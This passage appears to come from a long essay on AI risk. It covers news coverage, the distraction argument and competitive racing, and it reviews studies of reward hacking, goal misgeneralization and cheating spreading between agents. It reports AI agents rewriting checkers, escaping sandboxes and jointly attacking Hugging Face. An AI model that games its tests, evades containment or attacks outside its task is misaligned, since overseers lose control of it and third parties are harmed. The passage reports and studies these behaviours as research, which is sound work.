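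Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from them. Of six categories, societal risks were the most common, existential risks came fifth, and environmental risks came last. The same researchers used different categories for articles from six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), where the most common category combined socioeconomic and environmental harms. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms.

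Extinction therefore did not dominate the news in these years, at least outside paywalls. The researchers could not collect most paywalled articles. The finding weakens the complaint that doomsday talk had taken over the debate, but it does not show how many articles about present harms editors would have published without such talk.

Some critics have changed their minds about the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about it. He thought events had supported neither the version about individuals' opinions nor the version about groups that lobby governments. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Some politicians, including Bernie Sanders,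 have taken up both causes.

The unwillingness that Narayanan mentions is also visible in research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that over 80% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences stayed within either safety or ethics. A handful of researchers provided most of the links between the two. This division could make competition for grants and jobs more likely, but the figures only cover co-authorship, so they don't show whether either field loses money to the other.

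Whether attention to AI risk distracts institutions from other concerns remains an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls it contested. The review treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but not as an answer to whether AI risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

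In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally, drawing on press articles and interviews. According to its first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
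- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear of AI and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates while playing down the risks of their products. Governor Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed California's SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention to one concern need not reduce attention to the other.

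Swoboda and colleagues make a good case about companies and investment, but Newsom's veto is poor evidence on legislative time. California's lawmakers, their staff and lobbyists had already spent months on SB 1047 before it reached his desk. Whether the bill displaced other work depends on whether they would otherwise have spent those months on a different AI bill, on housing, or on nothing much. The deepfake laws at least show that the bill did not take up all the available time. Swoboda and colleagues also rely heavily on the 2023 analysis for their view that present harms have kept their share of attention, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter asking for a pause. They concede that there are some trade-offs. Cleaning biased or abusive text out of training data, for example, might be a priority for someone concerned about discrimination but do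 little to prevent a catastrophe.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) answers Nature's editorial differently. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, but managers overruled them and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the true risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that when everyone's life is at stake, an acceptable risk would be at most about one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is far higher. So people who want to set the danger aside bear a heavier burden of proof than people who want to examine it, and Price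 thinks the editors fell far short of meeting it.

Price is right that Nature's editors needed a much stronger case to call these warnings "fearmongering". But we can't use his principle to decide whether the warnings displace other concerns, because justified concerns take up time too. A hospital that postpones hip operations during an epidemic has displaced them, even if it was right to do so. Price asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk, and recommends that the same community work on them together to avoid wasting resources. His advice is sensible, but it leaves open how to divide a fixed budget.

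Most of the disagreement about displacement is therefore about the size of the risks. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is impossible will see every hour spent on it as wasted, even if other causes lose nothing, while someone who puts the risk at 5% will accept a good deal of displacement. The 2023 analysis came to the same conclusion, and ended by questioning whether the argument about distraction was worth having.

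### Criticism of capitalism as the thing displaced

None of these studies measured criticism of capitalism. The immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, and the search data covered topics such as copyright and the names of campaigners. A person can worry about all of these and still think private ownership and the pursuit of profit are fine, as Clegg presumably does. Concern about job losses comes closest to criticism of capitalism, but people may blame the machine rather than the employer. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment also asked participants how important other societal issues were, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits. Polls show widespread fear of AI and widespread distrust of the people who run AI companies, but they don't show how either affects the other.

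Warnings about AI can prompt criticism of capitalism rather than displace it. Chiang's essay starts from Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI, and Couldry's Jacobin article starts from the two resignations. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

A better experiment would measure different outcomes. Researchers could send people a weekly news digest for three months, randomly assigning each person to read about extinction from AI, AI companies' market power, or an unrelated subject such as archaeology. Afterwards they could ask everyone to name the country's most serious problems and who is to blame for them, to divide $100 among campaigns that include a trade union and an anti-monopoly group, and to choose what to read next from a list of articles. Dividing the money would force a trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require. Half of the extinction digests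 could also explain how competition between companies makes the danger worse. If only the digests without that explanation reduced donations to the union, the problem would be how journalists present the risk, which they could change without dropping the subject.

Researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures to worry about extinction, so they need a different method for studying institutions. Because the statement of May 2023 came suddenly, they could compare newspapers that gave it a lot of space with similar ones that gave it little, and count their articles about monopoly, wages and corporate lobbying before and after. They could do the same with committee hearings and foundation grants. They would have to count articles about every industry, because an editor might make room for a story about extinction by cutting one about supermarkets. They would need totals as well as shares, because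 coverage of AI grew so fast after ChatGPT that criticism of AI companies could become a smaller part of it while reaching more readers than before. If the displacement claim is right, the total should have fallen, or grown more slowly, at the newspapers that gave extinction the most space.

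## AI dangers that do not depend on the profit motive

If a government nationalized the leading AI companies and merged them into a single public laboratory, some problems would probably shrink. The laboratory would not need its chatbots to keep people talking so that they renewed their subscriptions, and no investors would complain about a late release. But the researchers would still train models in the same way, and if that method can produce unwanted goals by itself, changing the owner would not be enough to make AI safe.

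Developers can't write a goal directly into a modern AI model. In reinforcement learning, software has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they can only infer from the model's behaviour what goals it has learned.

### How training produces unwanted goals

An AI's reward is sometimes misspecified, meaning that the score it is trained to maximize leaves out something the designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, for example, an OpenAI system circled a lagoon in flames because that earned more points than finishing the race. Laws have the same weakness, since people can follow the wording and defeat the purpose.

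In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules and trained an open model to get the best outcome it could under each. They based 32 of the systems on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. The researchers never prompted the model to look for loopholes, yet it rediscovered 61% of these known loopholes. They did give it a hint by banning each loophole it found and listing the bans in the next prompt, but the same model found only 43% when it was given a growing list of bans and no training. The model had no client who would profit from loopholes, as companies' lawyers do, but it found many of the same ones because they raised its score.

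An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The agents had learned to go right, which was simpler than getting the coin and had earned exactly the same reward in training.

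In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents often gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. The agents had come to treat a means as an end, as critics say capitalism does with money, but a shortage of keys in training was enough to cause this.

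The CoinRun failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. That is encouraging, but the fix depended on knowing which object to move. Developers of a general-purpose assistant can't tell in advance which of the many regularities in its training it will learn to pursue instead of the intended goal.

A model can also raise its score by tampering with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. (Many use the term for misspecified rewards as well.) Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine some numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It gets one file containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another containing a program that checks the answer. It can edit both. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 27, these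 are some of the things it might submit:

| Submission | Score | Puzzle solved? |
|---|---|---|
| (2 + 7) × 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 × 3 + 7, which makes 13 | 0 | No |
| 2 + 3 + 7, after changing the target to 12 | 1 | No |
| Any answer, after rewriting the checker so that it always passes | 1 | No |

Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, training rewards the model only for its score. It therefore encourages both kinds of cheating as strongly as the right answer, and cheating works even on puzzles the model can't solve.

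Khalifa and colleagues put eight small open models through reinforcement learning on these puzzles. Two learned to cheat, and the others got better at arithmetic. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger OpenAI model. They had followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2%, fewer than 200, were cheats. After another round of reinforcement learning, one model cheated on 96% of the puzzles, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, prepared the same way, hardly ever cheated. The study involved no product to sell or launch date to meet, and a public laboratory that filtered its data in the usual way could make the same mistake.

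### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams whose members read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how this affects cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code that recognized particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

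Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, where an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

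Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid had planted honest agents too. When they stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating by the last round of the first problem, compared with 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

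These agents earned no money and had no rivals to beat. Of 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. Vaid thinks agents may take acceptance as permission, or may copy a cheat because it shows them a method that works. Under either explanation, the agents take cues from others, so they differ from the strawberry picker, which has a fixed goal and ignores what others think.

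The results are limited because fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases.

A much more serious case happened outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when about 1,200 of them, which it had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. Like Vaid's agents, many had tasks they could not complete honestly, though in this case nobody had intended that. Some risked failing their own task to produce information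 that would help the others.

### Separating technical causes from commercial ones

A defender of the root-cause claim could reasonably reply that OpenAI is racing its rivals, and that a laboratory with more time might have isolated its agents properly and checked that their tasks were possible. Nearly all of the most capable models come from firms under competitive pressure, so nobody can compare them with equally capable models from a public laboratory.

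Testing more companies' models doesn't show why the models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) covers five models from American and Chinese firms. Most of them cheated more as tasks got harder, and instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating without ending it. This might be because the firms use similar training methods or because they are all in a hurry. METR's investigation also didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to find out how the "motives" behind such incidents arise from the conditions in which they train and use their models.

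Differences between firms are a little more informative. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same customers, so competition doesn't make this failure inevitable. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may depend on the test.

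The CoinRun experiment separates the causes most clearly. The researchers trained the agents themselves, on a game, with a correct reward, and the agents still learned the wrong goal. But those agents were far simpler than today's models. Khalifa and colleagues used language models, but these came from companies such as Alibaba and Meta, and the examples of cheating came from OpenAI's model. A model's origin can matter a good deal. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on one set of cheats, then tested them on new ones. After this training, Alibaba's Qwen models cheated more only when asked to, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not they were asked.

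The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is the closest thing to the imaginary public laboratory. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe experiments there on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and on Olmo 3, a family of models from a non-profit institute that publishes its whole training process. In one experiment, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then gave the models reinforcement learning on problems where those cheats worked, without mentioning the cheats in the prompts. Both of the non-profit's models learned to cheat, and neither of OpenAI's did.

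This is the best evidence that cheating doesn't need a profit motive, although the researchers had taught the models which loopholes existed. It is less clear that cheating leads to anything worse. After the training, one Olmo model failed 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but overall misalignment scores in the four Olmo runs were only between 5.7% and 12.8%. Cheating may not explain all of the increase, because one comparison model, trained with the loopholes closed, also became slightly more misaligned. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* contrasts these inconsistent results with an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which models that learned to cheat went on to commit sabotage and cooperate with malicious users.

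Together these studies show that training can produce cheating and wrong goals even when there are no shareholders. They can't show how much of the most advanced models' misbehaviour comes from rushed development, and a public laboratory might well take more care.

### Slow institutions and fast machines

If corporations and AI share a mechanism, as stars and fusion plants do in Alexander's comparison, the history of corporations should be a guide to what AI will do. Pessimists say that societies have failed to align corporations, which move slowly and are made up of people, so aligning faster systems will be even harder. Optimists reply that societies have lived with corporations for centuries, so they may manage AI too.

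Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, gives the best version of the optimists' argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She takes the standard argument that AI threatens humanity and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match human ones, and corporations can do far more than any individual. The argument then implies that corporations will take control of the future, but few people consider them a threat to human existence. Perhaps they are safer because people run them, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. If so, Grace says, anyone making the argument about AI has to identify these differences and show that they matter. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

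Optimists have to assume that AI will do harm slowly enough for people to respond. Meta's big settlement came eight years after the first warnings about its feed, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in days. The pessimistic view requires a different assumption, that speed helps AI more than it helps the people overseeing it, who can also work quickly. Vaid could run the same situation thousands of times and change one label, though nobody can rerun 2018 with a different formula for Facebook's feed.

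A company can't duplicate its best lawyer, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and they will all share its faults. The pessimist's argument holds only if those faults do their damage before anyone corrects them. The optimist can answer that a developer that fixes a model can replace every copy it controls, though this doesn't help with copies that other people have downloaded.

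The optimist's case depends most on human staff. A company that wants to do something terrible needs people willing to do it, and some may refuse or talk to a journalist. Outsiders learned what was happening at Facebook and the Newark hospital because internal documents and recordings reached reporters. If AI agents do the work instead, this protection remains only if the agents also object and somebody listens. Vaid's agents responded to warnings in the team chat, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% copied a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat with no label.

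*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong institution. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so they are a better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do. Governments, which would oversee any public laboratory, also have a less reassuring record than companies, since they have fought world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities.

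### Whether AI is ruthless

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in a 2024 Jacobin cover story that superhuman agents ruthlessly optimize for a reward at the expense of everything else people care about. A reader replied that this needed an argument, since current language models did not look like ruthless optimizers and mostly accepted correction. If a superhuman agent is ruthless by definition, the claim is no evidence about the machines people will build, because few people would deliberately build one that was going to harm them. Someone might build one by accident, but anyone who expects this has to explain why.

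The reader's logic is right. The strawberry-picking AI is ruthless by assumption, so the story cannot show that a real system would be.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to supply the missing argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless. He thinks they get nearly all their abilities by imitating human writing, and most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. But he argues that imitation can't take a machine far beyond what people already know. To found companies or invent new sciences by itself, an AI would have to search for actions that bring about a desired result, and it would choose whatever actions work. He thinks an AI that started with a rule against lying would end up with a rule against getting caught. Evolution gave people social instincts that restrain them, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows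 how to give a machine an equivalent.

His argument is strongest for a machine that learns only by pursuing results. Developers now combine imitation with more and more reinforcement learning, and a commenter on the essay suggested that optimists would expect such a system to keep the human-like goals it began with. Experiments so far don't settle whether it would. Some models trained on the arithmetic puzzles switched from solving them honestly to cheating, but Llama 3.1-8B didn't, so the outcome seems to depend on the model and its earlier training.

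In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another organization to learn how a test was scored, which makes it harder to say that present models aren't ruthless. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in those tests took no part, though some may never have had the chance.

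## Moloch: competition that leaves everyone worse off

A group of people can do ruthless things even when none of them is ruthless. Scott Alexander described how this happens in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", more than three years before he replied to Chiang. "Moloch" has become shorthand for competition that everyone would like to stop but nobody can stop alone.

### Ginsberg's Moloch

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem "Howl" (1956) for whatever was destroying the people he admired, and filled his description with prisons, banks, armies and skyscrapers. Many commentators think this Moloch stands for capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it, but that the poem is about something wider. He reads it as an answer to who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He writes that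 nobody believes in the demon, but that imagining the system as a person makes it obvious how little it resembles one. Alexander's Moloch is only a name for what happens when people respond to incentives, unlike Stross's corporations, which have goals of their own.

In one of his examples, a country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate this, but each obeys for fear of the others.

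In another, some rats reach an island with so much food that they have time to make art. They breed until food runs short. Rats that give up art to search for food then raise more young than the rest, and eventually no rat makes art, although none of them decided to abolish it.

Alexander's most realistic example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation struggling to survive against rivals. If it lets quality fall too far, Americans will stop buying its coffee, and if it cuts wages too far, its pickers will leave. But suppose someone discovers a toxic pesticide that raises yields, and the customers don't know about it. An owner who refuses to use it has higher costs than the others and may go bankrupt. Once every plantation uses it, none has an advantage, and the customers are still being poisoned.

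Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. When people compete for one thing, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else, the others must do the same or lose. Afterwards their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost the thing they gave up. If the competition is fierce enough, this continues until they have given up everything that doesn't help them win.

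He names four things that have prevented this so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination, meaning enforced agreements. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a plantation with coffee-picking robots has no reason to keep human pickers content.

How well the rule holds depends heavily on how fierce the competition is. A plantation that barely breaks even may have to use the pesticide, while Meta's large profits gave it a good deal of choice about its feed.

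### Greed, conspiracy and pollution

In a multipolar trap, competition pushes every participant into conduct that leaves all of them worse off. Alexander's clearest case is a lake shared by a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, and the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same incentive to do this, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

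This can happen even if the farmers aren't greedy. A farmer who loves the lake can run his filter, but he can't keep the water clean by himself, and he may go out of business trying. The farmers aren't conspiring either, since they would all be richer if they agreed to run their filters and kept the agreement.

The trap also differs from an ordinary externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A chemical plant upstream that poisons the lake harms the farmers but loses nothing itself, so its owner will probably fight any rule against the pollution. The farmers in the trap are harmed by their own pollution, so each has a selfish reason to vote for compulsory filters.

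Competitors who escape a trap like this can leave other people worse off. Shops that sell windscreen wipers would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but their customers would pay more. Competition law therefore forbids the shops to agree on prices. The same kind of law can obstruct AI companies that want to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

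### Two laboratories

A simple game shows how the trap works for AI. Two labs, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or fast. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

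Suppose a government fines any laboratory 2 points for going fast. If B is careful, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 by going fast, less than the 3 it gets by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by going fast, less than the 1 it gets by being careful. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, so each laboratory ends up with 3 and neither pays the fine. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that would punish it, and still race until the rule exists. The rule stops working if inspectors catch only half of the offenders, because the expected fine is then 1 point, exactly what a laboratory gains by going fast.

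The laboratories might also restrain each other without a government if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. Going fast first gains a laboratory 1 point now but loses it 1 point in each later round, so it leaves the laboratory worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one half. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because a laboratory that expects its next model to settle the contest has no reason to fear losses in later rounds.

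Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that if they were only 95% selfish, the outcome would change. That much concern for others isn't enough in this game, where each laboratory would have to value the other's points at least half as much as its own. But real laboratories put billions of other people at risk, and even slight concern for so many people could outweigh the advantage of winning. Concern for others can also be a reason to race, though, if a laboratory believes its rivals would be more reckless with the same technology.

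The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. If two fast laboratories would probably kill everyone, including their own staff, the payoff for both going fast should be far below 2. If it is below 1, a laboratory with a fast rival does better to be careful. A chief executive who says that extinction is a real possibility and that competition leaves him no choice should therefore explain what he thinks the payoffs are.

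### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this kind of game to any number of teams. Each team has a skill level, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI and wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

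Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each of *n* teams will settle on

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

or on full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Any team that moved away from this level would do worse by its own standards. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 67%, and with five it is 80%. If μ doubles to 2, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, and two teams can both afford full precautions.

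Disaster becomes more likely when the two rivals know each other's skill. If the leader is more cautious than its lead allows, the other team can drop its precautions and overtake it. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, which averages one third when μ = 1, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* calls this effect of information surprising.

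This is a reason to worry about public league tables of AI models, but not about safety inspections, because the teams in the model learn about one another's skill but cannot check one another's precautions or enforce a promise. The model is also awkward for people who want to break up large technology companies, because it implies that fewer developers are safer. However, it leaves out what a single winner might do with its power, which is what opponents of monopoly fear.

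### Language models competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers tune language models to beat rivals. They used simulations of three kinds of competition, in which models tried to sell products, win votes or get engagement on social media. The models did better after tuning, but they also behaved worse:

| Competition | Gain | What rose with it |
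|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The largest figure means disinformation nearly tripled, but it could still have been rare, since the percentage alone doesn't show how much there was.

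The election result fits Alexander's rule best. Vote shares add up to 100%, so if every candidate used a tuned model, the gains would cancel out and voters would be left with more disinformation. The result also shows that the problem extends beyond commerce. But these figures don't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of chasing approval. A monopolist that tuned a model to sell more might get the same lies. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare a model trained against rivals with one trained on the same audience alone.

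### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

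In the two-laboratory game, a careful laboratory with a fast rival does worst. Investors didn't seem to expect that outcome for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for only 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price change could have many causes, but it gives no sign that shareholders punish this much caution.

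OpenAI also slowed down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was pausing its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay at OpenAI in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic's delay is therefore not a clean test of what happens when one careful firm slows down and its competitors do not.

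The six-week delay probably does little to postpone the danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate therefore doesn't show that rivals would cancel out a firm's restraint, or what would happen if Anthropic stopped all work on making its models more capable. It also doesn't measure the benefit of the delay. Six more weeks spent protecting the weights could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

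Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model they already had. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

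In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), a reader called Archimedes questioned whether the delay was a sacrifice, asking if Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, thought it was more than a delay because moving so many researchers is costly. He also explained why a company that is afraid of AI might refuse to stop alone. If it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping makes a good outcome less likely by its own estimate, and every company in the race can believe the same about itself.

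Amodei hopes to change the payoffs by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-laboratory game, being careful would beat going fast without any fine if the good staff and customers it attracted were worth more than 1 point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, and so draws others into that race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead helps Anthropic influence others but also speeds up the whole field.

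The delay shows that a company in a race has some freedom to be careful, so competition doesn't excuse everything it does. It is much less clear whether a company could delay for a year. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

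### Marx and the potteries

Karl Marx described the same kind of pressure in the chapter on the working day in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He says that capital takes no account of workers' health unless society forces it to, and that this doesn't depend on whether individual capitalists are good or bad, because competition subjects them all to "external coercive laws". He gives the example of an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The firms deplored the way children worked in their industry but said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent it. They asked for legislation, which would have served the same purpose as the fine in the two-laboratory game.

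In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a similar appeal in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The potters had gone further by asking for the law itself.

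A socialist and someone who fears superintelligence can both accept this analysis. It gives the root-cause claim a mechanism. It also makes the characters of technology leaders, which are central to the projection claim, largely irrelevant. Replacing a reckless chief executive with a kind one achieves little if the kind one has to match the same rivals. Alexander himself saw the connection to Marx. He admits to knowing very little about Marx, but says that people who sum up Marx's view as "capitalists are greedy" do him a disservice.

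### Where Marx and Alexander part

Alexander's list of traps goes well beyond capitalism. It includes arms races, politicians who support ever longer prison sentences to avoid looking soft on crime, and cancer cells that multiply until they kill the body. If he is right, abolishing markets would end one kind of competition and leave the others. Two countries without private companies could still race each other to build AI, just as the Soviet Union kept up a nuclear arms race without a capitalist economy.

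Alexander and socialists also want different remedies. Alexander thinks any community that gives up a destructive form of competition remains exposed to outsiders who don't. His answer is a superintelligence, which he calls a gardener, that shares human values and is far enough ahead of everyone else to suppress all competition permanently. Socialists want democratic control of the economy, including the development of AI.

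Alexander's remedy would give every laboratory a strong reason to finish first, because the first superintelligence would rule for ever. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the desire to finish first leads teams to skimp on safety. If the gardener's values were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it, because it would depend on nobody, whereas kings and dictators need generals and officials, who sometimes desert them. Democratic control would keep correction possible, but a democracy can make rules only for its own territory and still has to deal with rival states.

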